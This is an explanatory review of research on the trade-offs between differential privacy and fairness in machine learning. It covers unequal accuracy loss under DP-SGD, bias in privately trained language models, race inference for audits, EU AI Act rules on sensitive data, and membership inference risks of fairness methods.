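*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) tested DP-SGD on several tasks, generally with a target ε below 10. In one task, a network learned to tell men from women using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In another, a network learned to judge whether tweets were positive or negative from 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. With an ε of either 3.87 or 8.99, it learned the standard tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy than an ordinary network on the African American English tweets. The tweet task was somewhat artificial, because the private models learned too slowly and the researchers had to hint at the right answer by adding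 an emoji to most tweets.

Group size only partly explained which groups lost the most accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, with an ε of 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on common classes but did much worse on several rare ones. It still recognised reptiles well, although the data contained relatively few of them. When the researchers divided faces into 72 groups by age, sex and skin colour, the groups on which the ordinary network was already least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

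In the clearest example, the researchers cut the number of training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary network still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A network trained with differential privacy, at an ε of 6.23, recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, so the combination reduced accuracy far more than either did by itself. The 8s' gradients were large enough to stand out when only noise was added, and clipping alone made them small but left them pointing in the right direction. When the researchers used both, the noise was about as large as the clipped gradients, and the network never finished learning the digit. Training for longer used more of the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap.

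These experiments compared accuracy, so they show that a private model can be less accurate for some groups, but not whether it would also refuse more loans to people who would repay.

### Three sources of unequal harm

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, worked out why this happens in a small image network. They prove an upper limit on the error for each group of examples. The part that comes from the privacy noise is proportional to

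1 / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The share measures data imbalance. If two groups differ only in size and make up 95% and 5% of the data, the limit is 19 times as high for the smaller group. Groups with larger gradients lose more to clipping, so their clipping factor is lower. The feature-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the pattern that identifies a class with the size of the privacy noise. A badly written 8 has a weaker pattern than a neat one, so the noise can hide it even if the data contains many 8s.

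The formula helps explain why balancing the data may not be enough. Two groups of equal size can still differ in how strong their patterns are or how much clipping shrinks their gradients. Earlier researchers found in real data that even a majority group can lose more accuracy than a minority if its examples are more complex and produce larger gradients.

A higher upper limit alone does not prove that a group's error is higher, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected error, which also rises as a group's share or feature-to-noise ratio falls. In a simulation with four groups, the gaps between their errors widened as the researchers added noise.

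Their test on real pictures is weaker. They padded images and shrank them back to the original size, so the object filled less of the picture. Accuracy on digits fell from 97% with no padding to 86% with the most. Shrinking a picture also removes detail, which could hurt an ordinary network too.

### When more noise narrows the gap

Stronger privacy can narrow the accuracy gap between groups. In *Privacy at a Price*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models with many levels of noise on census data, a bank's marketing records and handwritten digits. As they added noise, the gap first grew, then shrank towards zero. With enough noise, a model is close to guessing for everyone, so it performs equally badly across groups.

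The researchers think a high level of privacy is sometimes a good choice. In the bank's records, the gap narrowed while overall accuracy stayed above 80%. But if most customers turn down an offer, a model can reach that accuracy by predicting that every customer will turn it down.

They also found that with a lower clipping limit, the gap did not widen until ε was smaller. On the census data, it began to widen at an ε of about 1 when the limit was 10, but only at about 0.1 when the limit was 1. A lower limit can help, even though clipping did the harm in the example of the 95 and five, because the noise is proportional to the limit. Lowering it cuts more from a minority's large gradients but adds less noise to what remains, and which effect is larger depends on the data.

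### Can better tuning close the gap?

In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that earlier studies had put private models at a disadvantage by using settings suited to ordinary training, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step). When they tuned the private models separately, those models were not necessarily less fair than ordinary ones.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, retested the claim on six datasets with an ε of 5. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings and chose the most accurate. For the gap in accuracy between two groups, the results were:

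| Task | Groups compared | Did privacy widen the gap? | Did tuning the private model narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | Men and women | Yes | Yes, partly |
| Predicting bar exam results | Men and women | No | Yes |
| Predicting re-arrest (COMPAS) | Men and women | Yes | Yes, fully |
| Predicting employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | No |
| Telling men from women in photographs | People with and without glasses | Yes | No |
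| Recognising digits | 2s and 8s | Yes | No |

"Yes" means a statistically significant change, and "fully" means that the gap between groups was no larger in the tuned private model than in the ordinary one. Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets, but of the four where privacy had added to the gap, it removed the added gap only on COMPAS. Even that result may be weak evidence about fairness, because the untuned private model for COMPAS seems to have barely worked, predicting that nobody would be re-arrested.

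The effect of privacy also depends on the measure used. On the employment data, privacy left the accuracy gap unchanged but widened the gap in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. On the income data, it widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap. De Oliveira and colleagues had used AUC, whereas most earlier studies used accuracy. Demelius and colleagues reanalysed their results and found that, even before tuning, privacy had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, so tuning had less added disparity to remove.

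Tuning is still worthwhile. Private models that Demelius and colleagues tuned directly were more accurate and had more predictable gaps than those using settings taken from other models. But every trial run on private data reveals a little more about that data, and developers rarely count this leakage toward the privacy budget.

Training on public data first may also help. Xu and Chen describe a 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues in which this greatly reduced both the loss of accuracy and the unequal effects. A pretrained network needs fewer private training steps, so training adds less noise. The benefit depends on the public data resembling the private data. Xu and Chen tested this by pretraining networks on ordinary pictures and then training them privately, with an ε of 3, on rotated ones. One network's accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 43% with a rotation of 45 degrees.

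For fairness, the public data has to resemble the private data for each group. A hospital that pretrains a skin cancer detector on public photographs of light skin may help its light-skinned patients most. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pretrained their face network on public images and still found a larger loss of accuracy for darker-skinned people. The unequal loss is well enough established that *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) assumes it and asks whether it is fair to set privacy budgets without considering how much each group loses.

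### Changing DP-SGD itself

In 2022, Esipova and colleagues proposed a modified version of the algorithm, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of cutting only the large ones. In the batch of 95 and five, it would divide every gradient by 10. The minority would still supply 34% of the total, and the update would keep its direction. But the majority's combined gradient would fall from 95 to 9.5 while the noise stayed the same, making both groups' patterns harder to learn.

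Demelius and colleagues also tested this version. When they tuned both algorithms, it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets, the photographs and the digits. It is a reasonable option because it seldom made anything worse and can be used without knowing anyone's group, but it is not a reliable solution.

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses importance sampling to draw members of small groups more often, so that each group supplies about the same number of examples to a batch. In the population above, a batch of 100 would contain about 50 examples from each group instead of 95 from the majority and five from the minority, and the minority would supply half of the clipped total.

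This reduced the difference between groups by 40 to 60 percentage points on photographs of celebrities, with an ε between 2 and 12, and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. Overall accuracy fell much further on the pictures of plants and animals, where some groups were very small. Drawing someone more often also exposes their record more often. In the example, each member of the minority is 10 times as likely to enter a batch as under ordinary DP-SGD, and the privacy guarantee has to cover the most exposed person. The developer must therefore add more noise for everyone or accept a higher ε. The method also requires knowing each person's group.

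Private training also limits the memorisation that makes many fairness methods fail on new data. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the average of any measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, can differ between the training data and new data by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ near zero, this is 5 percentage points if ε is 0.1, but 46 points if ε is 1 and 76 if it is 2. The proof therefore gives only a weak guarantee at the levels developers use, although the differences measured in the experiments were smaller with more privacy. Differential privacy can help with bias by making a correction to the training data more likely to work on new people, but it does not make a model fair.

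Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), a different private method, also seems to do less harm. It trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, the developer adds noise to the votes, and a final model learns from the resulting labels. Ferry and colleagues report that PATE affected groups less unequally than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. However, it requires suitable public data, and if only a few teachers were trained on members of a small group, the teachers' votes on that group may be close enough for the noise to change the result.

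Equal privacy is a separate aim from equal outcomes. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) introduces a version of DP-SGD that makes groups more equal in how much the model reveals about them, but lowers accuracy slightly. The method did not remove any unequal outcomes that private training had produced.

### Private language models

The evidence on language models is thin. It comes mostly from small models, and the results conflict.

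Developers can apply DP-SGD when they fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, did this with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, and text from Wikipedia. They measured how much more toxic the model's writing was when a prompt mentioned women instead of men, and how often it preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite:

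| DistilGPT2 | Toxicity gap | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.087 | 58.2% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.052 | 60.1% |

They conclude that differential privacy amplifies bias. The toxicity gap did grow well beyond its starting point, but it was largest with the weakest privacy, where it would be expected to be smallest if stronger privacy caused more bias. On the stereotype test, no private model was more biased than the starting model. Private fine-tuning just reduced bias less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and in some cases barely at all.

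Clipping, which shrinks large gradients, could explain part of the difference. Text with many feminine words produced larger gradients than text with many masculine words, and private training widened that gap. But every model used the same learning rate and a small batch size of 16, so tuning these settings might have reduced the harm.

Adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped reduced the increase in bias. In one comparison with an ε of 50, it lowered a measure of the toxicity gap from 0.098 to 0.065, compared with 0.027 without privacy. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD's limits on one record's influence do not hold if the developer duplicates records. A swapped copy adds a second record based on the same person's text, so the privacy accounting has to treat each sentence and its copy as one record.

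Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* that private fine-tuning can increase bias. It made their models worse at telling positive from negative examples when the text concerned protected groups. The size of the effect depended on both the dataset and ε.

Applying DP-SGD during pretraining is much more expensive. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested what they believed to be the only public language model that had gone through it, VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2. They compared it with two ordinary models from Google's Gemma series. The table shows how often each model gave the stereotypical version of a sentence a higher probability, where 50% means no preference:

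| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a blank | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0% | 54.1% | 57.6% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar does not settle | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar settles | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |

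The private model preferred stereotypes least on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that limiting the influence of each example weakens the associations between groups and stereotypes. But neither ordinary model is a proper control, because Gemma 3 comes from a later series and Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's design, is twice the size. The private model was also slightly worse at telling a sensible continuation from an irrelevant one, and a weaker model may score closer to 50% because it has learned less of everything. The smaller of the two ordinary models scored lower on every test, which fits that explanation. Where grammar settled the pronoun, the private model still preferred the stereotype as often as the others.

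When the models wrote text, the results were mixed. On one set of prompts, the difference in how favourably VaultGemma portrayed men and women was under 1 percentage point, compared with 4 to 5 points for the other two models. On another set, VaultGemma had the largest difference of the three. Its answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions showed almost no lean towards stereotypes, but when the text gave the answer, it was right only about a third of the time, which is what guessing among three choices would produce.

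All three were base models, so the study doesn't cover chatbots trained with instructions and human feedback. A convincing test would pretrain two identical models on the same text, one with DP-SGD and one without, and then tune both the same way.

### People who appear only once

Better algorithms may not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a lender's data includes only one widowed fisherman over 80, and a model trained without his record would have an even chance of judging him wrongly. Under pure differential privacy, a model trained with his record must still have at least a 0.5 / e^ε chance of judging him wrongly, which is 45% if ε is 0.1 and 18% if ε is 1. The lender has the information it needs to judge him correctly, but a strong privacy guarantee prevents the model from using much of it. If ε is 5, the minimum is only 0.3%, so at that level the harm comes from how DP-SGD works and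 not from the definition of differential privacy.

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) present a theorem about this kind of problem. They consider data with a few common types of people and a very large number of rare ones, and a procedure that makes no mistakes on any type that appears more than once. They prove that, with an ε below 1.11 and a small δ, the overall error can be under 2.5% while the error on the rare types is at least 50 percentage points higher.

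The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are typical of most datasets. Its rare types are also much narrower than the groups that discrimination law protects. In a collection of 160,000 celebrity photographs, the researchers combined 40 attributes, such as hair colour and glasses, and found many types that contained only one person. A dataset would rarely include so few women or black applicants, although it might include that few people who share a combination of several attributes.

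### Pure privacy and exact fairness

The conflict is stricter if a developer requires both pure differential privacy and exact fairness. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, proved that in some cases a private classifier cannot have exactly equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, even if the developer knows the whole population. Ferry and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof. Suppose the lender's procedure has some chance of producing a particular model from its 2,000 records. Those records can be turned into any other 2,000 by replacing them one at a time. With an ε of 1, each replacement can divide the chance by at most 2.7. After 2,000 replacements, the chance may have shrunk by a factor of about 10^868, but it cannot be zero.

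The procedure could therefore produce the same model from any other set of records, including sets on which that model would be unfair. If the lender promises that its procedure will never produce an unfair model, it can use only models that are fair on every possible dataset. Those models give everyone the same decision, so they are useless for lending.

The argument depends on treating a chance of one in 10^868 as a failure. Sanyal and colleagues object that it requires pure privacy, which developers rarely use, and a procedure that is fair every time. Ferry and colleagues think it also covers approximate privacy, because δ is usually tiny. Sanyal and colleagues seem to be right about the proof. If δ is above zero, a result with a probability below δ can become impossible after a single replacement, which breaks the proof's chain of steps. DP-SGD offers approximate privacy, so the theorem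 does not show that a model trained with it must be unfair.

Cummings and colleagues also proved that a procedure can be private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm for it. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents private versions of two methods for equalized odds, the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues and the training game of Agarwal and colleagues. Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy can be milder if the model may use people's group membership in its decisions, a practice that American law restricts in hiring and lending.

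## What does reducing bias cost in privacy?

Making a model fairer can expose people's data. A developer has to know which group each person belongs to in order to reweight records, constrain training or set separate thresholds for each group. Some fairness constraints also make a model memorise the records of people in small groups, which may let an attacker work out whose records it was trained on.

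### Inferring race from names and addresses

A model can still discriminate after race is deleted from its data, and the deletion makes discrimination harder to measure. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but cannot require applicants to state their race. The companies can ask applicants to volunteer this information, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

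Companies and regulators therefore often infer race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and addresses:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and a neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 members of group A and three in 1,000 of group B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 per 1,000 for A and 1.2 per 1,000 for B, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 67% chance of belonging to group B. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

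An American regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics replied that the method exaggerates disparities. Chen and colleagues use an invented city to show how this can happen. Its rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and its poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only addresses could assign everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group, or could count each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, and each resident of the poor one as 30% A and 70% B. The table gives the gap between the groups' approval rates under three lending policies. The first two policies come from the study, and the third reverses the preference in the second.

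| Lending policy | True gap | Likelier group | Partial counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all rich applicants and no poor ones | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favour group B over its neighbours by 10 points | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favour group A over its neighbours by 10 points | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Partial counting is exact when the lender treats neighbours alike, but it understates the gap when the lender favours group A within each neighbourhood. On real mortgage applications, using only addresses to infer race, Chen and colleagues found that partial counting tended to understate the gap, while assigning people to a group generally overstated it. The size of the error from assigning people depended heavily on how confident the auditor had to be before assigning anyone.

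*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that standard BISG estimates are biased unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics, and an auditor looking for discrimination cannot assume that. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot establish the true disparity. According to research cited in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the direction of the error can also vary with an area's racial make-up and people's economic position.

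Inferring race costs some privacy too, because the company ends up with a guess about something that its customers chose not to tell it.

### Audits that hide individual records

A trusted third party, such as a statistics agency, could hold people's protected attributes instead. The lender would send it a list of decisions and get back only the approval rate for each group. This adds no error if the two sets of records match, but anyone missing from the third party's files is left out of the audit, and the files are a target for thieves.

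Group totals can also reveal an individual's group. If the third party reports 12 applicants from group B on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and only one person applied in between, the lender learns that person's group. Adding random noise to the totals, as differential privacy requires, prevents this but makes the audit less precise, especially for small groups.

Encryption can remove the need to show anyone the records. In secure two-party computation, two organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. Additive homomorphic encryption lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. These techniques need not change the answer, but they don't correct bad data or stop the final totals from revealing something about individuals.

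LinkedIn combines several of these approaches to measure racial disparities among its American members. Its system, described in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), uses BISG estimates and a small survey in which members stated their own race. It protects the data with both kinds of encryption and with differential privacy. The survey gives LinkedIn some true answers to compare with the inferred ones, but they are reliable as a guide only if the members who responded resemble those who did not.

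Under the rules described in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), the company cannot assign any member a single race, and members can opt out. Opting out protects people who object, but it could skew the results if members of some groups opt out more often than others.

### What EU law allows

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. These "providers" could process this data where it was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

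The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers deployers, which use high-risk systems that others may have built, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that bought its scoring model from a vendor can therefore use data on ethnicity to check it for bias, and a chatbot developer can do the same for its model.

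All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and strong security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
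- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a permits but does not require them to look for such bias. Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test.

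Two of the conditions could make audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops a bank from sending data on its customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor. Secure computation might still allow such an audit, since the auditor would never see the data, but Article 4a does not address this method. The deletion rule protects customers, but bias can return as a model's users change, and the bank might then have to collect the data again.

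### Membership inference

Even if a company handles protected attributes carefully, the finished model can leak information about the people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's details tests whether that person was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, a model that predicts reoffending is trained on data about people with criminal records, so finding someone in that data reveals that they have one.

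The simplest attack works because models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. The attacker submits a person's record, measures the model's loss, and guesses that the record was a member of the training set if the loss is below some threshold. Researchers usually score the attack by averaging the share of members and the share of non-members that it identifies correctly, so random guessing scores 50%.

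Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether fairness constraints make this attack easier. They trained decision trees on half of the records in each of three real datasets, with and without the training game of Agarwal and colleagues, which they set to enforce almost exactly equal error rates. The attacker used a separate threshold for each combination of group and true outcome. On records of law students, divided by race, the results were:

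| Subgroup (share of records) | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, negative outcome (2.7%) | 43.4% → 54.3% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 81.8% |
| Non-white, negative outcome (2.3%) | 70.1% → 54.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| Non-white, positive outcome (13.5%) | 99.0% → 99.6% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 55.5% |
| White, positive outcome (81.5%) | 99.8% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 51.0% → 51.5% |

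In the first row, the constraint made the model 11 points more accurate on white students with a negative outcome in the training data, but only 1 point more accurate on new students in the same group. Most of the gain came from memorising particular students, and the attack became 11 points more accurate on them.

Chang and Shokri conclude that the loss of privacy falls on "unprivileged" subgroups, meaning those the original model served worst. In this case, the subgroup belongs to the white majority. Its members had little to gain from the correction, because greater accuracy meant the model was more likely to correctly predict a negative outcome for them. In a bank's marketing records, a minority was more exposed. Attack accuracy rose from 64.5% to 70.7% on customers under 25 with a positive outcome, who made up 0.7% of the records. On the COMPAS records, divided by race, the increases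 were only 2 to 4 points.

These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do, because the researchers chose the best thresholds using the true list of members. In a very small subgroup, some threshold will seem to work by chance. But the same effect applies to both the ordinary model and the fair one, so it does not easily explain the increase. In a test on synthetic data, the accuracy of an attack using one threshold for everybody also rose on the smallest subgroup, from 52.9% to 60.8%.

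### Later studies disagree about fair models

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that fairness training made image classifiers less vulnerable to membership attacks, which guess whether a photograph was in the training data. They trained networks to recognise smiles from photographs in which one sex outnumbered the other nine to one, then applied a fairness method during training. The accuracy of a standard attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. With the fairness method, the network was less confident about most of its training photographs, so they were harder to distinguish from new ones. The researchers found similar results with other fairness methods and two other collections of faces.

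However, an attacker who could query both the original and the fair network did better, because the correction had changed the network's answers differently for members and non-members. The membership attack reached 60.6%, barely more than against the original network alone. An attacker could get both sets of answers by saving a service's output before and after its developer fixed a bias, and could even prompt the fix by reporting the bias.

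The increase was much larger when the attacker tried to guess a person's sex from the networks' scores. Accuracy was 56.5% using scores from the original network, 47.5% using scores from the fair one and 75.2% using both. Anyone who has the photograph can usually see the person's sex, so this kind of leak matters more for attributes that the attacker cannot observe directly.

A broader test suggests the type of model explains part of the disagreement. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) applied five fairness methods to decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks, using six real datasets and one synthetic one. No method raised or lowered the risk in every case. The training game Chang and Shokri used reduced the risk more than the other methods on random forests, but did poorly on single trees and neural networks.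 Reweighing usually reduced the risk slightly.

Small subgroups were the most exposed whichever method the researchers used. Under simplifying assumptions, Suleymanov and colleagues show that one record's influence on a model's predictions for its subgroup is roughly inversely proportional to the subgroup's size. Removing one person from a subgroup of 20 removes 5% of the data on that subgroup, compared with 0.05% for a subgroup of 2,000. Ferry and colleagues report a similar problem with tools that explain a model's decisions. Unusual members of minority groups face a higher risk of disclosure, partly because the explanations are more likely to include their records.

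### Which safeguards help

A simpler model memorises less. On the law students' records, limiting the trees to five levels of questions kept attack accuracy on white students with a negative outcome below 59%, with or without the constraint. With 15 levels, the constraint raised attack accuracy on the same group from 87.4% to 95.5%. But the five-level model met the constraint largely by making worse predictions for non-white students with a negative outcome. Its prediction accuracy for them fell from 33.4% to 13.3%, while for their white counterparts it rose only from 9.2% to 13.1%.

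Correcting the decisions after training also avoids further memorisation. On the invented data, Chang and Shokri found that the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues cut attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, while constrained training raised it to 68.8%. Again, the safer method worked by lowering the model's accuracy for another group, from 85.6% to 48.4%. Collecting more records lowers the risk without this loss of accuracy, but more people then have to hand over their data.

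Developers can also limit what an attacker sees. Tian and colleagues suggest rounding the model's scores, giving only yes-or-no answers, or blocking access to the biased version once a fair one replaces it. But a doctor may need the exact score, and regulators may require a company to keep old versions. The company could store these in an archive that customers cannot query.

Differential privacy is the only one of these safeguards that limits every possible membership attack. If an attacker starts with even odds, pure differential privacy caps their chance of guessing correctly at e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99.97% when it is 8. Real attacks often do much worse than the cap. With an ε of 0.85, the success rate of Tian and colleagues' attack on both networks fell from 60.6% to 53.4% for guessing membership and from 75.2% to 57.3% for guessing sex.

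This protection can remove most of a model's accuracy for some subgroups. In Suleymanov and colleagues' tests on a bank's records, private random forests reduced the success of most attacks to near chance. When no fairness method was used, accuracy for customers with a positive outcome fell by 40 points among those under 25 and by 35 points among older ones, but it rose slightly for customers with a negative outcome. The model had probably learned to give the more common answer more often, so the harm depended on the outcome as much as on age.

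A moderate privacy budget does not always avoid this. On the COMPAS records, privacy attacks on an underrepresented subgroup of white defendants stayed close to chance under only one of the five fairness methods tested at an ε of 3, and under none at an ε of 5. Accuracy for this subgroup still fell by as much as 49 points. Where privacy matters most, Suleymanov and colleagues recommend combining differential privacy with a simple model and a mild correction such as reweighing, then checking accuracy for each subgroup, which again requires the protected attributes.
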